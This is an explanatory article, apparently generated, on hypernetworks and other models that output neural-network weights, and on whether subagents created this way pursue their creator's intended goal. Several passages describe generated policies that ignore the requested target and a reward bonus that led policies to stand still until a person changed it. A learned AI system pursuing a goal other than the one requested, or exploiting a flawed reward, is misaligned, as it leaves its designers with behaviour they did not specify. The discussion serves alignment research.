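# Neural networks that generate the weights of other networks, and the alignment of the subagents they create

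## What does it mean for one network to create another, and why does it raise an alignment question?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training normally finds these weights through repeated small corrections, but another neural network can also output them directly, much as an image model outputs pixels. Researchers have used such weight-generating networks to adapt one design to many tasks, compress large models and estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Sometimes the generated network then acts in an environment, which raises the alignment question of whether it will pursue the goals that the designers of the generating network intended.

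Ariel Kwiatkowski, posting as kwiat.dev on the online forum LessWrong, asked whether anyone had tried to work with neural networks that predict the weights of other neural networks. He had in mind "something like subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. In his two-sentence proposal, an agent first learns about its environment, then creates a subagent by outputting either the subagent's weights or "some embedding of its policy". The subagent then collects the reward.

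In *how to choose a phd with ai safety in mind*, another LessWrong post, Kwiatkowski said he was about to start a PhD on multi-agent reinforcement learning for crowd simulation, and expected to work on AI safety later. His comment history, *All of kwiat.dev's Comments + Replies*, has no reply under the question about weights, but it has a short, friendly one under another of his ideas, which was to put a learning agent into a colony of simulated ants with fixed behaviour and see whether it could get them to carry their food to the wrong home. That learner has to redirect agents that already exist, whereas in the weight-prediction idea it makes the other agent, so any mismatch between their goals arises while it is making it.

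### Training a network and generating one

Each weight sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Two networks with the same wiring but different weights can do entirely different things. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that modern networks have millions or even billions of weights, and quoted Petar Veličković, a researcher at DeepMind, as saying that finding good values for them can take days, weeks or even months.

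The usual way to set a network's weights is gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. An algorithm then calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint and knows how the network is wired can run the network as it was at that point.

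Kwiatkowski's set-up uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards rather than from correct answers. The agent observes its environment and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps observations to actions. A policy's return is its total reward over one run, or episode, and the aim of training is to find weights that give a high return.

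Most of what follows can use the example of a cart on a straight track marked in metres. The policy observes the cart's position x and moves the cart by wx + b metres, so its only weights are w and b. Each step that ends at the 3-metre mark earns one point of reward. The weights w = −1 and b = 3 are ideal because the policy then moves the cart by 3 − x metres, which is two metres forward from position 1 and two metres back from position 5. Reinforcement learning could find these weights by trying values and keeping changes that raise the return. If the target then shifts to the 7-metre mark, the weights are wrong and the search has to run again.

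A generator avoids the second search. It is a model that takes in a description of what is wanted and outputs the weights of another network, the target network. A generator that is itself a neural network, and that outputs the weights in a single pass, is a hypernetwork. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *Hypernetworks*, gave the technique its name and compared the hypernetwork to a genotype and the network it generates to a phenotype. In one formula:

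θ = H_φ(c)

Here θ stands for all the weights of the target network, H for the hypernetwork and φ for the hypernetwork's own weights. The conditioning input, c, determines which network H produces. It might be a task label, a goal, a document or a record of past experience.

Let c be the cart's target position. A hypernetwork with three weights of its own could set w = φ₁ and b = φ₂c + φ₃. If training produces φ₁ = −1, φ₂ = 1 and φ₃ = 0, the generated policy moves the cart by c − x. Given c = 3, the hypernetwork generates the earlier policy, and given c = 7, it generates a policy for the 7-metre mark with no further training.

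Gradient descent still trains the system, but it updates only φ. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hypernetwork generates θ, the target network uses θ to process its data, and the error then travels back through the target network into the hypernetwork. θ is never adjusted directly, but is recomputed from φ and c whenever it is needed. Because every task shares the same φ, what the hypernetwork learns from one task can help with a related one, and the review reports the clearest gains where data are scarce. It advises against using a hypernetwork where ordinary training would do, because a second network makes the whole system harder to set up and train.

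A simpler design, one ordinary policy that takes the goal as a second observation, could handle the moving target just as well. But the difference matters for alignment. The ordinary policy receives the goal at every step, and anyone can change the goal while the policy runs. In the basic hypernetwork, only the generator receives the goal, c. The policy it generates receives positions, and any information that policy has about the goal is in its two weights.

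Kwiatkowski's sketch also allows the agent to output an embedding of a policy instead of its weights. A policy embedding is a short vector, perhaps a few dozen numbers, that represents the policy. Another component can use it to predict the policy's behaviour or build its weights. The cart's policy doesn't need an embedding, but a policy with a million weights might, because it is hard for any network to output that many numbers well.

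### Generating a small change to a large model

For language models the problem of size is much worse, and the usual way round it is to leave the big model alone and produce only a small correction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the form of correction that most of this work relies on, the low-rank adapter. Take one weight matrix W of a trained model and freeze it. Then add to it the product of two thin matrices:

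W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but specifying BA takes only r(d + k) numbers.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 each, so the adapter has 65,536 in total, which is 256 times fewer. These sizes are ordinary. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as its example of a layer's width and uses rank 8. However, BA can express only a restricted family of changes to W. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the changes needed to adapt a trained model mostly belong to this family, and in their tests on several language models the adapters matched or beat full retraining. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) calls the method a common technique for fine-tuning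 large models.

The savings are clearest in checkpoint size. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the checkpoint for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. A hundred adapted versions would then need about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes, because they all share one frozen model. Switching versions means subtracting one BA and adding another.

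Hu and colleagues found B and A by gradient descent, separately for each task. A hypernetwork can output them instead, and 65,536 numbers per matrix are far easier to output than 16.8 million. Saying that one network creates another is then a little loose, because the network that runs is the frozen model plus the adapter, and the generator produces only the adapter. Most of the new network's abilities, and probably most of its dispositions, come from the frozen model's training. Bad behaviour in such a network therefore has at least two possible sources, the frozen model and the adapter.

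### The house builder and the stairs

Subsystem alignment is the problem of building one agent out of parts that do not work against each other or against the whole. It includes preventing any part from optimising for unintended goals. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) treats it as one of four groups of open problems about agents that exist within the world they act in and, like everything else in it, are made of parts. A lightly rewritten version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), describes the aim as "one unified agent".

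Their example is an agent that builds houses and might reasonably hand the stairs over to a subagent. A subagent that cared only about building stairs would have no reason to stop when the house had enough of them, or to leave timber for the roof. The house builder therefore needs a subagent that cares about stairs in the context of houses. But if the subagent has to understand and want everything that makes a good house, the house builder has created a second house builder inside itself and saved no effort, as explained in the version on the website of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment). The subgoal has to be narrower than the main goal while still serving it.

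The cart shows how this could go wrong when the subgoal is passed on as weights. Suppose the target was always at the 3-metre mark during training. The earlier hypernetwork, with φ₂ = 1 and φ₃ = 0, generates a perfect policy for that target. So does one with φ₂ = 0 and φ₃ = 3, which ignores its conditioning input and always sets b to 3. Both earn the same return on every training episode, so further training on that target would not distinguish them. But when the requested target is 7, the second hypernetwork still generates a policy that drives to 3 and stays there. That policy competently does what its weights make it do, but the hypernetwork set those weights without using the requested target.

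Anyone can read the mistake directly from a policy with two weights. But a million weights, or an adapter spread over dozens of layers, contain no readable instruction such as "go to 3", and the policy's behaviour is the most obvious evidence of the target it steers toward. It would be premature to say that the cart policy has a goal of its own, and whether any generated network has one is a harder question. Either way, a creator already has a practical problem if it specifies one task and gets an agent that reliably does another.

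Generated policies share features with both of the cases that MIRI's text distinguishes. The text suggests that alignment might not be very hard for subsystems that humans design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, but that it is harder for subsystems found through search, where a process tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. In Kwiatkowski's sketch, the agent creates the subagent on purpose, which resembles the easier case. But if the agent is a hypernetwork, it learned to write policies through gradient descent, which is a search, and no step of the process need explicitly state what goal the new policy should have.

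### Learn, create, let the creation act

Kwiatkowski's sketch has three parts, which together provide a standard for judging how close any existing system comes to what he asked about.

- **Learn.** The agent gains experience of an environment, and what it later creates depends on that experience.
- **Create.** It outputs the weights of a policy, or an embedding that fixes the policy's behaviour.
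- **Let the creation act.** The new policy runs in the environment on its own, and its actions are what earn the reward.

Many systems meet part of this definition. A hypernetwork that generates an image classifier creates a network, but it has not explored an environment, and the classifier takes no actions. A language-model agent that investigates a problem and then starts a second copy of itself with written instructions has learned something and has created a subagent in the everyday sense. But it has not written any weights, and anyone can inspect its plain-language instructions. Ha and colleagues also built hypernetworks that regenerate the target network's weights at every timestep. An agent that did this to a policy would never stop setting the policy's weights, so the pair would be closer to one network with a complicated internal structure than to a creator and a subagent.

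Each condition matters for alignment. If the creator has learned nothing itself, a bad policy may show only that a human described the task badly. If the output is a prompt or a plan, the question of what is hidden in the weights does not arise in the same form. A creator that stays in control at every step can correct a policy that goes wrong, but not once the policy runs alone.

In Kwiatkowski's sketch, "learns about the environment" could mean long training over many episodes, which changes φ, or a short period of exploration whose record becomes the conditioning input c. The second reading is closer to the everyday picture of an agent that looks around and then builds a helper suited to what it found, but his words fit both. He also doesn't say whether the subagent's reward is used to train its creator. If it is, the creator gets better at making policies that score well, but as the cart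 with its fixed target shows, a good score can be weak evidence of what a policy will do when the request changes.

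## How does a network output another network's weights?

The cart's policy had two weights, so its hypernetwork needed only a short formula for each. A more realistic policy might have two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those two layers alone. A generator has to output all of them, preferably without being far larger than the network it generates.

In Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers (1992, 1993), a "slow" network learned to output changes to the weights of a "fast" network, depending on the context, as *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) explains. Ha and colleagues report that the early experiments were small, and that a version for recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, was mainly a thought experiment. In 2005, before the word "hypernetwork" was in use, Gomez and Schmidhuber used evolution to find a generator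 whose controller solved an artificial control problem. HyperNEAT (2009) also evolved a small network, which took in the position of a connection in a larger network and output that connection's weight. Ha and colleagues instead trained the generator and the target network together by gradient descent, which is usually faster.

### Building a weight matrix from slices

The most direct design gives the generator one output unit for every target weight. If its last hidden layer has 256 units, then outputting 65,536 weights takes 256 × 65,536 connections. That is about 16.8 million weights in the generator to produce a layer 256 times smaller. Ha and colleagues avoided this by running one small network many times, so that it outputs a different piece of the matrix each time. Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, used a version of this design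 to generate policies. It has four steps:

1. Divide the target weight matrix into equal square blocks, or slices.
2. Assign each slice an embedding, a short list of numbers that training will adjust.
3. Feed a slice's embedding and the conditioning input c into a shared network, whose outputs are the weights in that slice.
4. Repeat this for every slice, then arrange the slices in a grid to form the matrix.

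In symbols, the slice in row m and column n of the grid is

s_mn = H_ξ(z_mn, c)

where z_mn is the slice's embedding and ξ stands for the weights of the shared network. Together, ξ and all the embeddings make up φ, the generator's own weights. A slice embedding, unlike a policy embedding, works like an address, because it tells the shared network which part of the matrix to produce. Once training ends, the slice embeddings stay the same, and only c changes from one generated policy to the next.

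Ha and colleagues first tried their design on a small classifier of handwritten digits. A hypernetwork with 4,240 weights generated a layer of 12,544 weights from an embedding of four numbers. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% with ordinary training. In a much deeper classifier of small photographs, the hypernetwork cut the number of learned weights from 2.24 million to 148,000, but the error rate rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase to sharing one generator across layers, which forces some resemblance between their filters even though different layers need different kinds.

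### The size of the generator

Faccio and colleagues' settings allow a fuller calculation. They used slices of 16 by 16, so a 256 by 256 layer has 16 × 16 = 256 slices, each with 256 weights. Each embedding has eight numbers. The conditioning input is one more number, the return that the policy should achieve, so the shared network has nine inputs. It then has two hidden layers of 256 units and 256 outputs, one for each weight in a slice. Every unit also has a bias, a constant that it adds to its input, so the shared network's three sets of weights come to:

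(9 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) = 134,144

The embeddings add eight numbers per slice. A larger layer needs more embeddings but can use the same shared network:

| | 256 × 256 layer | 1024 × 1024 layer |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | 256 | 4,096 |
| Numbers in the embeddings | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Weights in the shared network | 134,144 | 134,144 |
| Generator's total | 136,192 | 166,912 |
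| Weights that it outputs | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |

The generator is about twice the size of its output for the smaller layer and about a sixth the size for the larger one. The two sizes are equal at around 541 slices, or 138,000 target weights. The generator can never be more than 32 times smaller than its output, because each slice of 256 weights needs an embedding of eight numbers. A complete policy generator is somewhat larger, because Faccio and colleagues used separate networks for the biases and for the policy's first and last layers, whose sizes depend on the number of observations and actions and may not be multiples of 16.

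The saving restricts what the generator can produce. With ordinary training, the 256 weights in a slice can take any values. Here, for a given c, they depend on only eight numbers, so the generator cannot produce most combinations of values, whatever the embedding. Low-rank adapters similarly save parameters by restricting the possible changes to the weights.

The request, c, is the ninth input to the shared network. It connects to the 256 units of the first hidden layer, so it affects the generated policy through only 256 of the network's 134,144 weights. If all 256 were zero, the generator would output the same policy for every request, as the cart's hypernetwork did when φ₂ was zero.

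### How the target network's error trains the generator

The generator learns from the target network's mistakes through the chain rule of calculus. Let L be the loss, which depends on the target network's weights θ, which in turn depend on the generator's weights φ. Then

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂θ × ∂θ/∂φ

Ordinary training also calculates the first factor, which is how much a small change in each target weight changes the loss. The second factor is how much a small change in the generator changes each target weight. Multiplying the two shows how to change the generator so that it outputs better weights.

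In the cart example, the policy moves the cart by wx + b, where w = φ₁ and b = φ₂c + φ₃. Suppose a teacher supplies the correct move each time, and the loss L is the squared difference between that move and the policy's. All three of the hypernetwork's weights start at zero, the target is at 3 metres (c = 3) and the cart is at 1 metre (x = 1). The policy moves the cart by 0 metres instead of 2, so L = (0 − 2)² = 4 and ∂L/∂b = 2 × (0 − 2) = −4. This gradient is negative, so raising b would lower the loss. A small increase in φ₂ raises b by three times as much, because φ₂ is multiplied by c, while a small increase in φ₃ raises b by the same amount. The gradients are therefore −12 for φ₂ and −4 for φ₃, and gradient descent raises φ₂ three times as fast as φ₃.

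If the target is always at 3 metres during training, this ratio holds at every step. Training ends with φ₂ = 0.9 and φ₃ = 0.3, which gives the correct value, b = 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 = 3. But for a target at 7 metres, the hypernetwork sets b to 6.6 and the policy stops 40 centimetres short. Gradient descent has found a hypernetwork in between the one that uses the request correctly and the one that ignores it.

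In the version with slices, each embedding gets a gradient only from its own slice, but the shared network gets gradients from every slice, so it learns patterns that are useful across the whole matrix.

Training this way raises two practical problems. First, Chauhan and colleagues point out that the usual methods for choosing a network's starting weights don't guarantee sensible starting weights for the target network, because the generator now outputs those weights. Faccio and colleagues found that their untrained generator produced weights much larger than usual, so they multiplied each layer's weights by 2/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Second, the chain rule requires ∂L/∂θ, but a policy's return comes from an environment that usually provides no such gradient. Faccio and colleagues therefore trained an evaluator to provide one.

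### Learning from finished networks

A generator can also learn from networks that are already trained. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hypernetworks, which learn from the target network's performance on a task, from generative models, which train on a collection of checkpoints. The generative models learn what the weights of trained networks look like and produce similar ones, much as an image generator does with photographs.

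One tool for this is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns a checkpoint's weights into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the weights from the code. After training, the decoder can turn new codes into new sets of weights. Another tool is diffusion, which most image generators use. Training adds random noise to a checkpoint's weights, and the model learns to recover the originals. To generate a network, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Some systems combine the two by running diffusion on the codes.

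Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*, built an early large example, which they called G.pt. They saved 23 million checkpoints from over 100,000 training runs, along with each checkpoint's score. Some of the networks classified images and others were policies for Cartpole, a standard control task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. G.pt takes in a network's starting weights, its current score and the score that the user wants, and outputs new weights. Its training loss is

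‖θ* − G(θ*_j, θ, ℓ*, ℓ, j)‖²

Here θ is an early checkpoint from a training run, with score ℓ, and θ* is a later checkpoint from the same run, with score ℓ*. θ*_j is θ* with noise added at level j. The loss is the squared distance between θ* and G.pt's reconstruction of it, and computing it doesn't require running the target network.

This helps in reinforcement learning because the return only has to be recorded and needs no gradient. Starting from random weights, G.pt could produce a working network in one update. Standard gradient methods needed thousands of steps to match it, but they eventually overtook it. G.pt also struggled to exceed the best scores in its collection, and each version handled only one task and one network design. It was far larger than the networks it generated. The Cartpole version had 347 million weights and generated policies with 1,250.

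A hypernetwork is trained to make its target network do a task well, by whatever means, whereas a model like G.pt is trained to output weights close to those of an existing network. G.pt's kind of training therefore also favors reproducing whatever else is in those weights, including any unwanted behavior they produce.

### One network, many lists of weights

Weights are harder to model than images, partly because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units that each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The incoming weights are 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, and both outgoing weights are 1. When x is 3, the hidden units output 3 and 0, and when x is −3, they output 0 and 3. The network outputs 3 in both cases because it calculates the absolute value of x.

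Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 and leaves the outgoing weights at 1 and 1. The network still calculates the absolute value, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But if a generator averaged the weights from before and after the swap, both incoming weights would be zero and the network would output zero for every x.

The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten units and roughly 10⁵⁰⁷ for 256. Two training runs can therefore arrive at the same solution with weights that look unrelated. Other changes also leave the function intact. In the example, doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the output. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) lists these symmetries and the large number of weights among the three main challenges of generating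 weights.

End-to-end training largely avoids the problem because its loss depends on what the target network does, which doesn't change when its units are reordered. A loss that compares weights directly penalizes a correct network if its units are in a different order from those in the training example. Diffusion models can, in principle, learn several separate solutions without averaging them, but they still have to learn that the reordered versions are equivalent.

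Researchers have tried several remedies. Peebles and colleagues added copies of their checkpoints with the units randomly reordered to the training data, and without these copies G.pt badly overfitted its training set. Researchers can also align the checkpoints first, reordering the units in each one to match a common reference. A third option is to take all the checkpoints from a single training run, which keeps the units in the same order but yields nearly identical networks.

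### Are the generated networks new?

A generator that has learned how weights work should be able to produce good networks that aren't in its training collection. Accuracy alone can't show whether a generator has learned this, because one that only memorised the collection could also get excellent scores by outputting copies.

Peebles and colleagues checked G.pt for memorisation with a nearest-neighbour test. They gave it random starting weights from a training run it had never seen, and compared its output with the 200 checkpoints from that run and with the millions in its training data. They counted it as a sign of generalisation if the nearest checkpoint came from the unseen run. The versions for Cartpole and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, passed every time. The version for handwritten digits passed for most requested scores, but its pass rate fell to about 15–20% when it was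 asked for a very low loss or error.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. The 200 checkpoints included the starting weights, which G.pt had received as input, so a generator that returned its input unchanged would have scored 100%. G.pt did more than that, since its networks worked. But passing shows only that the output was closer to the unseen run than to the training data, which is little evidence of how new the solution was.

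Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, ran a more demanding set of tests on G.pt and three other generators that learn from checkpoints. They measured the distance from each generated network to the nearest training checkpoint, and for G.pt they also searched through every possible reordering of the hidden units. They then compared the networks' behaviour, including how far their mistakes overlapped. Finally, they checked whether much cruder ways of making a new network would do just as well:

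| Generator | What it generates | Crude method that did about as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Classifiers of photographed house numbers | Adding random noise to a checkpoint |
| G.pt | Classifiers of handwritten digits | Adding random noise to a checkpoint |
| HyperDiffusion | Networks that encode 3D aeroplane shapes | Adding random noise to a checkpoint |
| p-diff | Two layers of a photograph classifier | Averaging 16 checkpoints, or sampling each weight from a bell curve fitted to the checkpoints |

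Nearly all the generated networks were close copies of a training checkpoint or blends of several. For HyperDiffusion, 94.4% of them were within a distance of 10 from a training checkpoint, although no two training checkpoints were within 50 of each other. The Hyper-Representations networks gave the same answer as their nearest training checkpoint on 98.5% of test images, whereas neighbouring training checkpoints agreed on 75.6%.

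p-diff at first seemed to be an exception, because its networks were more accurate than noisy copies that were equally different from the training checkpoints. But its 300 checkpoints came from consecutive steps of one training run and were almost identical to begin with. Its outputs clustered around their average, and simple averaging gave much the same accuracy and novelty.

Zeng and colleagues could not fix the copying by changing the generators' size, training time or regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its data too closely). Adding even one reordered copy of each checkpoint to HyperDiffusion's training data stopped it from producing recognisable shapes. They also trained an ordinary image diffusion model on 2,749 photographs of flowers, matching the number of checkpoints HyperDiffusion had, and it produced new images, so a shortage of examples alone doesn't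 seem to explain the copying. They estimated that weights vary in many more independent ways than images do, but say it is unclear whether this causes the copying.

The findings on G.pt conflict less than they seem to. Zeng and colleagues tested only the version for handwritten digits, and they requested a loss of zero, the setting at which Peebles and colleagues' own test had poor results. They did not test the Cartpole version, the only one that generates policies, so it is still unknown whether G.pt's policies were copies, and only the weaker test suggests they were not.

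Zeng and colleagues suggested building the symmetries into the generator, and *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) does so. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, trains a model to move random noise gradually toward realistic data. This model represents a network as a graph with weights attached to the connections, so that reordering the hidden units of its input reorders its output in the same way, and it doesn't have to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant. When trained on up to 100,000 independently trained networks, it generated networks whose accuracy and similarity statistics were much closer to those of the training networks than earlier methods achieved.

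The paper describes this as generation "beyond memorization". Its measurements are relevant to that claim because copying should show up as too much similarity. However, the measurements come from the paper itself, and "much closer" does not rule out some copying. Han and colleagues are more confident about the field as a whole, and say that generative models produce weights beyond those seen in training. That claim is too strong for the four systems that Zeng and colleagues tested.

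### What copying means for a subagent

A generator that copies is in effect choosing a network from a library. In Kwiatkowski's sketch, an agent would explore its environment and then retrieve an existing policy, perhaps with slight changes. That could still be useful, but the policy can be no better vetted than the checkpoint it came from. If the original policy drives to the wrong mark in a situation nobody tested, the copy will probably do the same. Vetting is likely to be thin when there are millions of checkpoints. The G.pt collection, for example, has 10 million Cartpole policies, and the recorded measure of each policy's quality is its return.

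Blending the weights of networks gives less predictable results. Averaging worked for p-diff because its checkpoints were nearly identical, but two working networks can have a useless average, as the absolute-value network shows. Test results for the original networks therefore may not hold for a mixture of them.

Copying makes a generated policy easier to check, because an engineer can find the nearest checkpoint, reordering the units where necessary, and see what is already known about that checkpoint. If newer generators really do produce new networks, this shortcut will stop working, and engineers will have to test each new policy directly.

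## Has a reinforcement learning agent been trained to output whole policies?

G.pt could generate working policies for Cartpole, but only after other training runs had supplied ten million checkpoints. GoGePo, a policy generator that Faccio and colleagues built, starts without any checkpoints. It takes a command to generate a policy with return c and outputs a policy. The policy then runs in the environment, and its actual return helps train the generator for the next attempt.

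### GoGePo's training loop

Two networks learn in GoGePo. The generator, G, turns a command into the weights of a policy. The evaluator, V, takes in a policy and predicts its return. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Run a policy.** Choose a command c, generate a policy for it, add a little random noise to its weights θ, and run it for one episode. Store θ and the return r in a buffer.
2. **Train the evaluator.** Draw stored pairs from the buffer and adjust V to bring its predictions closer to the recorded returns. The loss is the average of (r − V(θ))².
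3. **Train the generator.** Draw only the returns from the buffer and use each one as a command. Adjust G so that the evaluator's prediction for the new policy comes closer to the command. The loss is the average of (r − V(G(r)))².

The third step supplies the gradient that the environment lacks. V is a neural network, so gradients can be backpropagated through it to the policy's weights and then to the generator.

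Any policy minimises the generator's loss if the evaluator predicts that it will earn the commanded return. The loss penalises overshooting the command as heavily as undershooting it, so if the command is 300, predicted returns of 320 and 280 give the same loss. The generator therefore learns to match the commanded return, not to maximise it, and it has to be given higher commands to produce better policies.

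Faccio and colleagues requested a return 20 points above the best so far. Requesting low returns does little to uncover better policies, while requesting a return far above anything in the buffer takes the generator beyond what it has learned. Over five runs, this rule did slightly better than requesting the best return so far. They take this as a sign that the generator learns what makes policies better and can extend the pattern. The evidence for that is thin, because the advantage was small and 20 points is a large step in an environment where returns run from −100 to 100 but a tiny one where they reach 3,000.

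### Identifying a policy by its actions

Faccio and colleagues used policy fingerprinting, which identifies a policy by its responses to a set of test inputs. The evaluator contains 200 of these artificial observations, called probing states. It feeds each one to the policy, joins the resulting actions into one list, and passes the list to a small network that predicts the return. An evaluator that took in θ directly would have to learn that many different lists of weights make the same policy.

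For the cart, two probing states might be positions 1 and 5. The policy for the 3-metre mark outputs moves of 2 and −2, and the policy for the 7-metre mark outputs 6 and 2. If the reward is at 3 metres, the evaluator can learn to predict a high return for the first pair of moves and a low return for the second.

The probing states start as random numbers. Training the evaluator also adjusts them, which should move them toward observations where good and bad policies act differently. Reordering a policy's hidden units doesn't change its fingerprint, which solves the reordering problem. The fingerprint also helps the generator, because the generator's gradient passes through it and so excludes weight changes that don't affect the probing actions. However, a policy that outputs two numbers has a fingerprint of only 400 numbers but 65,536 weights between its hidden layers, so policies with the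 same fingerprint can still act differently in other states.

A fingerprint can also serve as a policy embedding. Faccio and colleagues gave the same 20 commands to generators from different stages of training and used fingerprints to plot the resulting policies. Early in training, every command led to a bad policy. By the end, the policies formed a path in the plot from the worst to the best.

### Results, and where the commands fail

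Faccio and colleagues tested GoGePo on control tasks, most of them in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Swimmer and Hopper involve moving a simple jointed body, InvertedPendulum involves balancing a pole, and in MountainCarContinuous a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Every policy had two hidden layers of 256 units. One rival method was augmented random search (ARS), which tries random changes to a policy's weights and moves toward those that raise the return. Another was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a single policy with the help of a network that predicts the value of each action. The table gives the average final return over 20 runs, with the standard deviation:

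| Environment | GoGePo | ARS | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 334 ± 16 | 342 ± 21 | 129 ± 25 |
| Hopper | 2,589 ± 300 | 2,340 ± 199 | 1,634 ± 1,036 |
| InvertedPendulum | 980 ± 40 | 936 ± 42 | 960 ± 175 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 93 ± 1 | 55 ± 33 | −1 ± 0.01 |

GoGePo clearly outperformed ARS only in MountainCarContinuous. It roughly matched ARS in the other three environments, although it learned faster in Swimmer and Hopper. GoGePo used the same settings in all four, while Faccio and colleagues tuned ARS separately for each. These are small tasks, though, and GoGePo had some difficulty with a fifth, InvertedDoublePendulum.

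The Hopper task normally gives a bonus point for every step that the robot stays upright. Faccio and colleagues removed this bonus for GoGePo and ARS because it led such methods to settle on policies that made the robot stand still. A generator learns to produce policies that earn a high return, so a flawed reward can misdirect it. In this case, a person had to notice the problem and change the reward.

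They also checked whether trained generators produced policies that achieved the requested return. In Swimmer and Hopper, the achieved return followed the command fairly closely. In InvertedPendulum and MountainCar, it was closer to a step, low for commands below some threshold and high for commands above it. Some intermediate returns may be impossible or very hard to achieve. In MountainCar, the car gets a large reward only if it reaches the top of the hill, so there may be no policy that earns half of it. The generators still found excellent policies in both environments, but a request for a mediocre policy might have produced an excellent one.

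GoGePo has all three parts of Kwiatkowski's set-up. The generator learns from experience of the environment, outputs every weight of a policy, and has no further influence on the policy during the episode. But the generator learns slowly, over many episodes, and stores what it learns in its own weights. The command specifies only an amount of reward, not the environment or the task, so a new environment requires a new generator.

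### Turning a short exploration into weights

In the other reading of Kwiatkowski's sketch, the agent explores briefly, and the record of that exploration becomes the conditioning input. This is close to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes. A standard test uses a five-by-five grid with a goal in an unknown square. The agent has four episodes of 15 steps each, and the goal does not move between them. A good agent searches for the goal in the first episode and goes straight to it in the others.

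Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2022), in *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that turns its record of observations, actions and rewards into a policy. A recurrent network first compresses the record into ten numbers, the task embedding e. A hypernetwork then outputs all the policy's weights:

θ = θ₀ + Me

Here θ₀ is a list of weights that all tasks share, and M is a matrix that determines how each number in e changes those weights. Training adjusts both θ₀ and M. Because e has only ten numbers, the policies can differ from θ₀ in only ten independent directions, however many weights they have.

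The starting values of M and θ₀ were crucial. Beck and colleagues set M to zero and gave θ₀ the usual starting weights for a policy. The hypernetwork therefore outputs the same policy at first, whatever the record contains, and has to learn to use the record. In Cheetah-Dir, where a simulated cheetah has to run either forward or backward, this method achieved an average return of 2,300, compared with 378 for a common way of choosing starting weights for ordinary networks.

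The fairest comparison is with an ordinary policy that receives e as an extra input. That policy scored 2,104 in Cheetah-Dir. The hypernetwork was significantly better in two of five environments and significantly worse in none. In Pick-Place, a robot-arm task, the hypernetwork succeeded in 42.9% of tests and the ordinary policy in 4.4%, a nearly tenfold difference. However, the ordinary policy's original developers had reported 29% on that task, a result that Beck and colleagues could not reproduce. The hypernetwork's success rate is about one and a half times that figure.

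*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler design. The 2022 agent mainly used a recurrent network with a separate training objective, reconstructing the episode from its embedding. In the 2023 version, the recurrent network and the hypernetwork learn together, with return as their only objective. They don't need an evaluator of whole policies like GoGePo's. The policy chooses its actions with some randomness, so making the actions that led to more reward more likely gives an estimate of the gradient.

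This design achieved the highest return in all three versions of the grid test. Beck and colleagues had expected one version, in which the goal is visible only at the first step of each episode, to be hard for an agent not explicitly trained to identify the task. The design also won by a wide margin in Cheetah-Dir and Ant-Dir, two running tasks with a choice of direction. It had no advantage in Walker, where 65 physical properties of a walking body vary from task to task.

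They then tried a memory test in the video game Minecraft. A red or green signal appears at the start, the agent passes through 16 rooms, and the signal determines which way it should turn at the end. The recurrent hypernetwork learned to turn the correct way within two episodes, while the more complicated method it was compared with did not learn to do so reliably.

Most of these results rest on three runs. Part of the improvement comes from giving the current observation to the generated policy as well as to the recurrent network. When Beck and colleagues did the same with an ordinary recurrent agent, it caught up in two of the four running and walking tasks. On ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks, success rates were 17.2% for the hypernetwork design and 13.9% for the competing design, but results varied too much between runs to favour either.

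Both agents create policies from experience, but the policies depend on a hypernetwork that outputs new weights at every step. The policy being rewritten also gathers the record, so there is no clear point where learning ends and creation begins. Freezing the weights after the first episode would produce a separate subagent. Neither paper reports trying this, and the frozen policy might not work well, since training doesn't prepare it to run for long without new weights.

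### Policies that keep their weights

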